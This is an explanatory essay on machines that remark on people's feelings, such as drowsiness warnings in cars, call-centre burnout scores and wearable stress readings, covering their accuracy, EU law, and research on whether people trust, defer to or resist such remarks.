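# When AI Comments on Human Emotional States: Trust or Resistance?

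## What does it mean for a machine to remark on how someone feels?

A machine remarks on how someone feels when it estimates a person's emotional or bodily state and comments on it to that person. Many machines now do this. The 2025 Nissan Qashqai, a family car, sounds a chime and displays "Take a break?" on the dashboard when its software detects that the driver is getting tired or losing attention. The driver can clear the message by pressing a dial on the steering wheel, but it may return later in the trip. Cisco's call-centre software looks for signs of stress in a worker's calls and, when the signs are strong enough, offers the worker a one-minute break before the next caller.

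When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital ordering software may interrupt to warn that the new drug could react badly with one the patient already takes. The warning is about the patient, so it isn't strictly a remark on how the doctor feels, but it puts her in a very similar position because a machine interrupts her work with a judgement she did not request and that may be wrong. Chatbots make their remarks in conversation. Someone sends a third irritable message at two in the morning asking about code that will not run, and the reply begins by saying that she sounds frustrated and might think about getting some sleep.

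People can believe such remarks, act on them, ignore them or resent them, and each response can be a mistake. Someone who believes a wrong remark may misjudge her own state, and a driver who resents being correctly told that he is drowsy may keep driving.

Research on machines that deal with emotion goes back to Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) previously known for her work in image and video analysis. Picard (2010) recalls in *Affective Computing* that a journal rejected her first paper on the subject, and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995 anyway. Her book *Affective Computing* (1997) defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". It expressly set aside the question of how people feel about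 their computers, but researchers soon returned to it. *Computer Response to User Frustration* (Klein, 1999) describes a program, built by a student at MIT, that responded in words to a user's annoyance. A year later, Picard warned that users might feel uneasy about a machine sensing things they did not know they had expressed. Much of the commercial work is now called emotion AI, meaning systems that infer emotion from a face, a voice, text, behaviour or bodily signals.

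### From signal to remark

When a machine remarks on how someone feels, a sensor picks up a signal, software infers an emotional state from it, the machine turns that inference into words or an icon, and the result reaches someone who might object to it.

Drowsiness warnings in cars show the sequence clearly because European law specifies much of it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out how these systems must work in new types of car. The signal usually comes from the steering. A tiring driver makes fewer of the tiny corrections that keep a car straight and more large, fast ones, and the car starts to wander in its lane. The required system must work without biometric information such as facial recognition, though a manufacturer may add other sensors for other purposes. The system described in Volvo's *Driver alert*, for instance, also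 has a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes to judge where she is looking.

The next step is the inference, or reading, which is the machine's estimate of the person's state, whether or not the person ever learns of it. Since no instrument measures sleepiness directly, the regulation ties the reading to the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale of verbal descriptions from "extremely alert" to "fighting sleep". The car must issue a warning at level 8, "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may issue one at level 7. Manufacturers must test how well the system's readings match the scale on at least ten people. Cisco's software instead trains a separate model for each worker, using metrics and transcripts from at least 120 of that worker's calls, and then computes a "burnout score" at the end of every call. A score above a set threshold triggers the offer of a break.

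How the machine expresses the reading is a separate choice. The display in Honda's *Active Safety System* shows a coffee cup beside a gauge of four bars. The bars go out as the driver's attention falls, and at two bars a message suggests taking a break. The notification in Cisco's *Enhance wellbeing and engagement with automated wellness breaks* has two buttons, "Take a break" and "Later". Some of these messages disclose little about the reading. "Take a break?" is advice, and the driver has to infer that the car's software has classed her as tired. Cisco's help page for administrators describes a burnout score, while its page for workers refers to predictions about when a break would help most.

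Who receives the result may matter more than any of this. The European rules confine a drowsiness system to a closed loop and let it continuously record only the data it needs to function, so normally only the driver receives the result. In the call centre, the worker sees the offer of a break, but Cisco also gives supervisors a report that counts each worker's breaks alongside workload and performance. Cisco instructs its customers not to use the outputs for appraisal, pay or discipline. But it also says that more breaks indicate higher burnout scores, so a supervisor can roughly estimate a worker's score from the break count.

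Showing a reading to someone else can help the person it describes. Picard tells of Jodie, a young autistic woman who began pacing when the organisers of an event delayed her talk. A friend told her to stop because pacing was not helping. Jodie was wearing a wristband that recorded her skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, which fell while she paced. When she showed him the recording, he promised not to tell her to stop again, though he had not believed her when she said that pacing helped. The story also suggests that people can trust a reading much more than the person's own word. A manager might do the same, with worse results for the employee.

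### Fatigue, stress and emotion

"Tired", "stressed" and "upset" pose different problems for a machine, although people use the words almost interchangeably at the end of a bad day. There is also reason to expect people to react differently depending on which word the machine uses to describe them.

Fatigue is a bodily state with an obvious remedy and fairly visible effects. Anyone can check whether a car is drifting. There is also decent reason to trust the machine over the driver, since, as Volvo warns its customers, tired drivers are often unaware that they are tired. Telling a driver that they are tired implies little blame on a family holiday, but a lorry driver whose employer reads the log might hear it as an accusation.

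Stress is harder to identify because it combines bodily arousal with a judgement that the demands are too great. Sensors capture the arousal. Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, becomes more active, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant. Jodie's trace reached its highest peaks while she gave her talk, but we can't tell from the curve alone whether she was frightened or enjoying herself. At work, a remark about stress may come across as concern or as a verdict that the worker is not coping.

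An emotion such as anger or shame is usually about something, and the same scowl may mean anger at a colleague or trouble reading small print. When Picard reviewed the psychology of emotion in the 1990s, she found more than a hundred definitions, with no agreement among them. Researchers mostly measured emotion by asking people how they felt, and Picard thought the answers unreliable. There is therefore no firm standard for judging a machine's reading. People also ordinarily treat each person as the main authority on her own feelings, so contradicting someone about her anger is more presumptuous than contradicting her about her sleepiness.

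European law makes a similar distinction, though not a clean one. Recital 18 of the EU AI Act counts happiness, anger, shame and other states as emotions, but excludes pain and fatigue as physical states. This matters because the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), the ban doesn't cover a system that alerts a pilot to fatigue. But under the same guidelines, employers may not use AI to detect burnout or to monitor general stress levels in the name of health and safety. The guidelines make an exception where stress creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals.

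The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The law can therefore treat a program that analyses the sound of a worker's call differently from one that reads the transcript, even if the worker receives the same remark. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that the line between emotion and fatigue is thin, because tired people make faces that an observer can mistake for emotion. The objection seems right, since a camera could record the same slack face whether someone is sleepy, bored or sad.

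### How remarks differ

Two remarks with identical wording can be very different events for the person who receives them, depending on five features.

One distinction is whether the person asked for the remark. Someone who opens a stress app on her watch wants a reading. Remarks that people neither requested nor expected are the natural place to look for reactance, the urge to restore one's freedom when a message seems to threaten it. The same program can do both, as at Cisco, which sends workers unprompted offers of a break and also lets them request one.

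The remark may also be wrong. Hyundai's *Driver Attention Warning operation* says that the car may suggest a break to a driver who does not feel tired, and that a tired driver should stop even if no suggestion appears. Volvo lists some causes of such errors. Strong wind or a rough road can make an alert driver steer like a drowsy one, and lane-keeping aids can hide the drifting that would reveal drowsiness. The person's disagreement does not show whether she or the machine is mistaken, since she may be tired without knowing it. A study of wrong remarks therefore needs an independent measure of the person's state, or has to introduce errors deliberately. It also has to check for deference, in which a person revises her own view of how she feels to match the machine's reading.

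Whether a remark is lawful can depend on privacy. The European Commission gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, which is prohibited. The same technology is allowed for an employee's personal training, provided the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect promotion or anything else in the working relationship.

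A remark about how someone feels may stand alone ("you seem tense") or come with advice ("you seem tense, so take a minute"). If an experiment always pairs the remark with advice, it is hard to tell why a person refuses the advice. She may reject the description of her state, or she may accept it but dislike being managed.

Finally, a system may comment repeatedly. Cisco caps its offers at one every 90 minutes and three per shift. Nissan's manual sets no such limit, and Volvo's warnings escalate if the driver ignores them, until the car may brake to an emergency stop. Repeating a message can reach a driver who missed it the first time, but it can also cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less as warnings become frequent, repeated or irrelevant. People's reactions to a first remark are therefore poor evidence of how they will react to later ones.

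### Trust and resistance

Researchers define trust in different ways, and the definition affects how they measure it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude, the confidence that a human or machine helper will further one's aims when the outcome is uncertain and one could be let down. An older, widely cited definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* connects the two simply: a person forms an intention by weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. A driver may think well of her car's drowsiness system and still not rely on it for a five-hour night drive. For a machine's remarks about feelings, the most useful definition of trust is willingness to rely on the machine, which researchers can measure with questionnaires or by observing what people do.

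*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people act on a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning when it comes, and reliance means going without precautions as long as no warning comes. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation.) The narrower sense matters here because these machines are silent most of the time, and people can draw conclusions from the silence. A driver who thinks "the car would have warned me by now" and skips her usual stop is relying on the system, although nothing visible has happened. Compliance makes sense to the extent that warnings are usually right, and reliance makes sense to the extent that silence usually means nothing is wrong.

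Resistance means any form of pushback, including annoyance, ignoring the remark, complaining, switching the system off, deceiving the sensor, or refusing to use it. The easiest form for software to record is an override, in which the person dismisses a warning and carries on as before. People can also resist a system they trust. A call-centre worker might believe her burnout score is accurate and decline the break for that very reason, because her supervisor can see how many breaks she takes.

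Lee and See argue that trust in a machine should match what the machine can do, so trust is not always the better response. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours, and the crew did not step in before it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. By that standard, a person who ignores a machine's wrong remark about their mood is using good judgement.

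A person's attitude toward a system can differ from their behaviour. A driver might find the chime patronising and rate the system two out of ten, yet comply by pulling in at the next service station every time it sounds, because a needless stop takes ten minutes and a missed one could kill her. She does not rely on it, since she also stops every two hours whether or not it has sounded. Her brother might rate the same system nine out of ten but drive on through the chime because his ferry leaves in forty minutes. On a questionnaire, he would appear to trust the system more than she does. Lee and See expect such gaps because how people use a machine depends on time pressure, workload and effort as well as on what they think of it.

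Behaviour also needs interpreting, because it depends on the choices the designers left open. Volvo's drivers cannot switch off the tiredness alerts, so leaving them on is no sign of acceptance. European rules let other manufacturers offer a way to silence the warnings, but a driver who hates them has to silence them again each time she starts the car. In Cisco's program, closing the notification or doing nothing has the same effect as pressing "Later", so workers who resent the offer, are busy or never notice it all have their break postponed. The European rules also allow a car to treat improved driving as the driver's acknowledgement of a warning, so a driver can quiet the chime by steering more carefully for a while, even if she doesn't believe she is tired.

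## Are the readings right, and do people believe them when they are wrong?

A driver who doubts the chime may be right, because the accuracy of a reading varies a lot with what the machine measures. Watches do tolerably well on sleep and much worse on stress, at least when judged against the wearer's own account.

### What a stress score measures

For *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch and surveyed them four times a day for 85 days. One survey item was "I feel stressed right now", which students rated from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and movement. The researchers averaged these scores over the half hour around each answer and checked whether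 a student's average was higher than usual when that student reported feeling more stressed than usual.

The watch's stress score barely rose when students felt more stressed. Among the 730 students with enough data, each extra point of felt stress went with about half a point on the watch's scale. Going from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would therefore change the score by about three points, whereas going from morning to evening changed it by almost 23. The standardised link was 0.026, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell in perfect step. The link also varied a good deal between students, and the estimated spread implies that for roughly a third of them, the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

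The watch did somewhat better on tiredness. Its "body battery" score, an estimate of the wearer's remaining energy, had an association of −0.082 with feeling tired, which is negative as expected because a fuller battery should mean less tiredness. For sleep, the association was 0.26, and when a student rated a night one point better, the watch recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep.

There are reasons not to judge the watch too harshly. It is a 2018 model, as the5krunner's *Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress* (2025) notes. The students were also fairly relaxed, rating their stress at 2.4 out of 7 on average, which left little variation for a sensor to track. A single question is also a crude measure of stress. But the researchers used a single question for sleep too, and the link between the watch's readings and the students' answers was ten times as strong for sleep as for stress.

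I think the main problem is not the age of the sensor.

 

A newer watch would still measure arousal. Heart readings are no better than skin readings for separating fear from enjoyment, because both emotions speed up the heart and make the intervals between beats more even. To tell them apart, a machine would need to ask the wearer or know what was happening around them.

*Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 students for 28 days and found that Garmin's stress score rose with positive moods of high or moderate intensity but had no association with negative ones. The score was lower when students felt calm or relaxed. The paper attributes this to the score's dependence on the parasympathetic nervous system, which settles the body into rest. A high score then means only that the wearer is not at rest, and the paper calls the name "Stress Score" misleading. *Assessing Stress Level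 Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate tracked self-reported stress better than any other bodily measure, while Garmin's score added only marginal predictive value.

The watch may still be right about the body. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier work in which stress scores from the same watch model stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. A person in that state is under physical strain, but she is also right to say that she doesn't feel stressed. Using the word "stress" for both the strain and the feeling causes confusion. Eiko Fried, a co-author of the student study, told Leiden University (2025) that the watch data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

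### Faces, voices and text

Systems that read faces have a related problem, because they record expressions but usually comment on feelings. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) had people photograph themselves in daily life and write down how they felt. A web page then showed them how Morphcast, a commercial system, had classified their faces. After about a week, participants described recurring errors, which suggests a more systematic problem than the occasional bad photo.

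Howell and colleagues also cite a workplace study by Kaur and colleagues, in which a face-reading system agreed with workers' own reports less than 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many emotions the system could choose from, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and about 14% with seven. Other audits cited by Howell and colleagues found that some systems recognise joy and surprise better than anger, fear and sadness, the states a machine is most likely to remark on. One audit found that software rated Black faces as angrier than white ones.

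Software can detect a real feature of someone's voice and still misread their emotion. *Speejis* (2025) describes software that adds emojis to voice messages according to the emotion it detects. Two participants disputed the results, so the researchers played the recordings back. One participant and the researchers then noticed that the participant's tone fell at the end of sentences. The software had apparently picked up on this falling tone, but it may be a habit of speech rather than a sign of gloom.

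How accurately AI reads emotion in text depends a lot on the software. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) analyzed people's messages with a program that finds emotion words and sorts them into five categories, then showed them the results. Four participants said the results did not match what they had felt. A current language model reads far better and can often tell that "fine, whatever" does not mean the writer is content. But it still has only the words, and someone may type curtly because she is furious or because her train is about to enter a tunnel. A participant in *Rewriting the Self* (2026), which studied how people react when AI rewrites their negative thoughts, said, "This large model knows nothing about me beyond the written text."

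### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose someone builds a much better stress detector than any of these. It catches 80% of stressful intervals and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Whether its remarks are usually right still depends on how often the person is stressed.

If a person is stressed in 50 of 1,000 intervals of a few minutes each, the detector catches 40 of the 50 and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950, which is 95 times. Its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is therefore 40 out of 135, or about 30%. For someone who is stressed in 300 of the 1,000 intervals, the same detector catches 240 and raises 70 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is about 77%.

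| | 50 stressful intervals in 1,000 | 300 stressful intervals in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 240 |
| False alarms | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 77% |
| Share of silent intervals that are free of stress | 99% | 91% |

In general, the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of intervals that are stressful, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate in calm intervals. When *p* is small, false alarms outnumber correct ones because most intervals are calm. To reach a positive predictive value of 80% for the calmer person, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%.

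The bottom row of the table relates to Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. The calmer person has little reason to act on an alarm but good reason to trust the absence of one. The more stressed person should take alarms more seriously and be less reassured when there are none.

An overall accuracy figure does not show any of this. In the first case, the detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 intervals correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as about 90% accurate, even though seven in ten of its remarks are wrong. A device that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 95%.

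Laboratory results can mislead in the same way. Experimenters induce stress on purpose, so stressful intervals are much more common in their data than in everyday life. *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to* (2025), which put 35 undergraduates through standardised stress tasks, reports that most studies test a detector on a single dataset and rarely check it on other devices or populations.

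Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for detection, but the system will then miss more real cases. Siepe and colleagues found an unusually large number of Garmin stress scores at exactly 25, the top of the range Garmin treats as free of stress. They speculate that the company wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. Frequent false alarms do change how people respond to later ones, and fewer alerts would annoy people less, but adjusting scores this way would also make the measure less accurate.

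### False heartbeats and a random needle

One might expect people to notice when most of a machine's remarks about them are wrong. The experiments suggest that they often don't.

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that false information about their own bodies can change people's judgements. In 1966 Stuart Valins showed male students photographs of semi-nude women while playing sounds that the men took to be their own heartbeats. The men rated a picture as more attractive if the fake heartbeat had changed while they looked at it, as though they had inferred their feelings from the sound. Costa and colleagues (2016) applied the effect in EmotionCheck, a wearable device that kept people's anxiety down in a stressful situation by giving them false feedback of a slow heart rate.

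In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) showed people random readings of the emotion in their writing. Participants wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved beside the text box, and a caption said that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a small bias that made it drift slowly towards one end. Participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 7, and the median answer was 5, "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate.

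Only 12 people took part, four of whom were contacts of the researchers and helped refine the system along the way, and "slightly accurate" is only mild approval. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how common such belief is, but the participants' comments help explain how it survives. One blamed their own input, saying "I did not give it enough to work with". Another first called the meter somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events was negative, then recalled that the other two were very positive and decided it was rather accurate. A third thought the reading was too gloomy for what they had written, but added that the week had been emotionally hard. Springer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the participant thought the algorithm could detect their real mood behind the text.

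### "Alert and engaged" or "stressed"

A larger experiment from the same research group used a real signal. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, began with a survey of 188 people. Respondents were strongly interested in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many expected such a system to measure their emotional experience objectively.

Respondents in Hollis's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, could choose up to three kinds of data to track and give a main reason for each. People who wanted to track their use of time mostly hoped to improve or to reach a goal. Those who chose mood or stress more often wanted to understand themselves, and one remarked that they sometimes could not identify their own emotions. Someone with that difficulty has a good reason to buy a tracker, but would find it hard to judge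 whether it works.

The second part of the research involved 64 participants and a sensor of skin conductance, the measure of bodily arousal that Jodie's wristband recorded. According to the dissertation, the person holds a small sensor between thumb and forefinger, and a watch vibrates when her skin conductance rises. Hollis and colleagues presented the same kind of data to three groups. They told one group that it showed when participants were "alert and engaged", told another that it showed when participants were "stressed", and gave a control group no interpretation.

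The label changed how people judged their own emotions. The difference was statistically significant in a sample of 64, which shows that the label probably had an effect but not how large the effect was. Some participants deferred to the system over their own judgement because they believed that it had privileged information about their emotions.

These people did not believe a false reading, though. Their skin conductance really had risen, and "engaged" and "stressed" are both possible descriptions of someone whose arousal is rising. The E-meter shows that people can accept a reading with no basis, whereas the experiment by Hollis and colleagues shows that a designer's choice of word can determine how people interpret a real but ambiguous signal from their own bodies. The second situation is probably more common with commercial devices.

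Many people in both experiments tested the system, but *On Being Told How We Feel* found that they still deferred to it. One reason is that their tests were weak. One E-meter user typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it recognised nice words. If we ignore the gauge's slow drift, a random gauge would pass a two-word test one time in four, so about 25 in every hundred people who tried it would see what looks like confirmation. Participants could also explain failures away, so failures weakened their belief in the system less than they should have. Springer and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The researchers had told participants that the algorithm was intelligent, and participants looked for evidence that it was.

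It is even harder to tell when a skin-conductance sensor is wrong. A user can startle herself or slow her breathing and feel whether the vibrations change. If they do, she learns that the sensor responds to her body, but not whether "stressed" is the right word for what it detects. She could easily take the response as evidence that the label is right.

A remark about someone's emotional state may also change that state, in which case the person who agrees with it is not mistaken. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found that presenting a fast heartbeat through vibration or sound could raise both anxiety and heart rate. Raether, Nirjhar and Chaspari (2022), in *Evaluating Just-In-Time Vibrotactile Feedback for Communication Anxiety*, found that vibrations at random moments appeared to worsen measures of stress. Neither result requires belief in a reading, since a buzzing wrist may be unpleasant in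 itself. But if someone says she feels tense after reading on her watch that she is, a questionnaire alone cannot show whether she relabelled an ordinary feeling, became tense because of the message, or gave the answer she thought the researcher wanted.

People do not always defer to the readings. Hollis reports that users of tracking systems doubt the analysis more when it shows something negative about them. In two later experiments, she varied the stated purpose of a tracker, telling some people, for instance, that it would help them reduce stress and others that it would help them understand themselves. The descriptions made no significant difference to well-being. A machine's framing can change how people interpret a moment of arousal without much effect on how they feel in general.

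### Why people think the machine must know

Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from their posts. They examined participants' "folk theories", the informal accounts laypeople develop of systems they cannot inspect. Some participants thought that emotion recognition must be accurate because it was AI, and AI is accurate. Grill and Andalibi call this a "techno-promise" theory because it rests on the technology's general reputation rather than on anything the particular system has done.

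Advertising adds to that reputation. *Emotional Biosensing* (Howell, Chuang and colleagues, 2018) collected claims from the makers of consumer devices. Promotional material for Microsoft's fitness band promised a device that "can know me better than I know myself", and a wristband called Feel was marketed as the world's first emotion sensor. When a device contradicts a customer who has accepted such a claim, she can conclude that it is working as advertised.

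People also believe readings of their personality, not just their passing moods. Springer and colleagues describe earlier work on KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users thought the algorithm was likely to be more credible than their own statements about themselves. They could correct its description, but even those who disagreed with it were reluctant to, and one reasoned that "that's who the system says I am".

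Some of Grill and Andalibi's participants, however, doubted that any technology could detect inner emotions by observing people from outside. Grill and Andalibi also cite a study of emotion recognition in education in which students questioned the system's accuracy without being asked. A student whose teacher might see the result has a stronger reason to look for errors than someone playing with a gauge on a web page, and this difference in stakes may explain much of the difference in trust.

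### Belief, liking and obedience

Participants in these experiments believed a reading, or let it influence them, when believing it had no practical consequences. They did not have to take a break, miss a ferry or explain themselves to a manager. The experiments therefore don't show that people generally trust machines that comment on their feelings.

People can dislike emotion readings they believe and appreciate ones they doubt. Many of the people Grill and Andalibi interviewed were uncomfortable with the prospect of accurate emotion recognition, and some saw it as a threat to their agency, so greater accuracy would give them a reason to resist. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* found that 58.3% of those who saw an analysis of their own messages appreciated the system or the idea behind it, despite concerns in the group about its accuracy. They may have found it useful to stop and consider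 how they sounded.

People can believe a reading without following the advice that comes with it. A call-centre worker, for example, may believe her burnout score and still decline the break. The E-meter and the vibrating watch gave no instructions, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would have complied.

It is unclear whether people defer to a chatbot as they did to a gauge. A chatbot can give reasons for its reading, and Springer and colleagues cite evidence that short explanations increase trust. But users wrote the messages the chatbot is reading and have a fair idea of how little they reveal, while few people know their own skin conductance. In *Rewriting the Self*, one participant dismissed the machine's opinion altogether "because it doesn't think". That study did not give people false readings, so it can't show whether they would believe them. A direct test would have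 a chatbot tell randomly chosen users that they sound upset, whatever they had written. Researchers would then need to measure separately whether users believed the remark, liked the chatbot and followed its advice.

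## Can a machine earn trust by acknowledging a feeling?

When a colleague says "you seem upset", the upset person may learn that the colleague noticed and was willing to mention it, though she usually learns nothing about her own mood. People might likewise trust a machine more for making such a remark, even if it tells them nothing new about how they feel.

### Why the remark builds trust between people

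Alisa Yu, a researcher in organisational behaviour at Stanford, became interested in emotional acknowledgment while interviewing nurses in a children's intensive care unit, who told her that putting their patients' fear into words created trust. Kinni (2021), in *All the Feels*, describes the practice as noticing a nonverbal sign of emotion, such as a frown or a grin, and mentioning it. *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) reports six studies of it, including a field study of hospital employees and others in which participants watched videos of two actors in a workplace break room.

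Participants reported more trust in people who acknowledged an emotion than in people who didn't, and the difference was larger for negative emotions than for positive ones. Naming the emotion also earned more trust than naming only the situation behind it, as in "You looked upset after that meeting" compared with "It looked like the meeting went poorly". Telling a happy colleague that she seemed upset still earned more trust than saying nothing, but telling an upset colleague that she seemed happy did not.

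Yu and colleagues explain these results with costly signalling theory, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s. Zahavi argued that a peacock's display is a believable sign of fitness because it also attracts predators, which a weak bird would be unlikely to survive. Asking an upset colleague how she is may take half an hour and lead to an awkward conversation, so a person who didn't care would probably pretend not to have noticed. Participants did see acknowledgment as costly, particularly for negative emotions. The theory also helps explain the results for wrong guesses, because someone who mistakes cheerfulness for distress has still offered to help, whereas the opposite mistake gives an upset person nothing they need.

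The studies measured trust by asking people to rate it. But in the video experiments, the raters were onlookers, who could appreciate the kindness of "you seem upset" without the discomfort of hearing it themselves. Those experiments may therefore overstate how welcome the remark is.

### What a remark can signal when it costs nothing

Suppose half of a worker's colleagues care about her and half do not. When she looks upset, the caring ones say something 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time. If a colleague says something, the chance that he cares rises from 50% to about 86% (0.6 divided by 0.7).

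The remark is informative only because the two groups behave differently. They will do so as long as the goodwill a speaker gains, *b*, outweighs the trouble for someone who cares but not for someone who doesn't:

*c*(caring) < *b* < *c*(uncaring)

If speaking up took no effort, both groups would do it equally often and the chance would stay at 50%. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. If AI makes an act as easy for people who once found it hard as it is for everyone else, the act no longer distinguishes the two groups. If AI halves the effort for both groups, the act still partly distinguishes them.

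A chatbot can say "you seem upset" with almost no effort and without having to sit through an awkward half-hour afterward. It would also say much the same to anyone who typed the same words. If trust depends on the speaker taking on a real burden, a user who understands this about chatbots should trust the chatbot no more after the comment than before. She should also value the words less than she would from a person and give the chatbot no credit for a well-meant wrong guess.

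The explanation might still apply to machines in some form. People may judge effort by how a message reads, in which case a detailed and specific reply should earn credit whoever wrote it. They may also respond to computers socially out of habit, so the remark should earn trust even when they know no person wrote it. Or the organisation behind the machine may be giving something up. When call-centre software offers a worker a one-minute break, for example, the employer loses a minute of her work. If she thinks the offer is sincere, she may trust her employer more without thinking any better of the software.

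A machine's remark about a user's annoyance could also comfort her without making her trust its judgement about anything. It therefore matters whether a study measured trust, comfort or continued use.

### An apology from the computer

Some of the earliest evidence came from the MIT program that responded to users' annoyance. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999), 70 people played a dull treasure hunt in a computer maze for five minutes, with a chance of winning $100. For about half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. The schedule in Klein's thesis lists nine freezes, totalling 81 of the 300 seconds and coming closer together towards the end. Players often reported that they had been close to valuable treasure but couldn't reach it.

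Each player then answered one of three on-screen questionnaires. The first did not mention the delays. The second let players report the delays and describe how they felt. The third asked how frustrated they were and responded to the answer, for instance with "it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game". It asked whether that was about right, let the player correct it, expressed sympathy and apologised for the computer's part in the experience.

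Everyone then played again, without delays or a prize, for at least three minutes and at most 20. Among players whose first game had frozen, those who received the acknowledgment played for 967 seconds on average. Those whose feelings the computer had ignored played for 698 seconds, and those who had only been able to vent played for 540. Five of the twelve people in the acknowledged group were still playing at the 20-minute limit, so their average would have been higher without it.

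Players in the venting group also told the computer that they were frustrated, so the chance to say so can't alone explain the extra playing time. But the successful program acknowledged players' frustration, let them correct that acknowledgment, expressed sympathy and apologized, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The groups were also small, with 11 or 12 people in each.

The experiment measured how long players kept playing, and its questionnaire did not ask about trust. The three groups did not differ significantly in how frustrated or satisfied they later said they had felt. Klein considers such self-reports unreliable and takes the longer play as a sign of relief. That is plausible, but longer play isn't obviously good for the players, who spent the extra time on a boring game with the system that had annoyed them. The full version of Klein and colleagues' paper discusses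 possible misuse as well as benefits.

A later experiment by Timothy Bickmore and Picard did measure trust. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy* describes how people spent a month with one of two versions of Laura, a computer character that encouraged them to exercise. Both versions used the same exercise scripts, but one also asked about and responded to users' feelings, made small talk, and adjusted its language over time. Its users agreed more strongly with the statement "Laura and I trust one another" and were keener to continue working with Laura. This is some of the best evidence that a machine can earn trust through social behavior, although the small talk may have contributed as much as the response to feelings.

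### The AI label effect

Klein's players knew they were dealing with a computer, so the experiment can't show how the same words would have worked coming from a person. Researchers can now easily make that comparison by having a language model write a convincing reply and then telling people that a human wrote it.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply from either a human or an AI, with a sometimes false label saying which. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had answered them (the AI label effect). According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these two differences cancelled out when the labels were truthful, and people felt equally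 heard by either source.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also cites research in which people benefited from disclosing their emotions during a 25-minute conversation, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. Venting had no measurable effect on Klein's players, but they were filling in a form, which replied "Great! Thanks for your answers" rather than acknowledging their feelings.

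In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) kept the source of the replies constant and changed only who people believed had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found AI-written replies more supportive and caring when they thought a human had written them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. They also valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected an AI had helped write it.

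These results fit well with the idea that acknowledging a feeling earns trust because it seems to involve a sacrifice, since the words stay the same while the supposed sacrifice disappears. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found a similar pattern in messages between people, where readers treated a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of its sender's moral character. It argues that the effort of putting a feeling into words helps show that the feeling is real.

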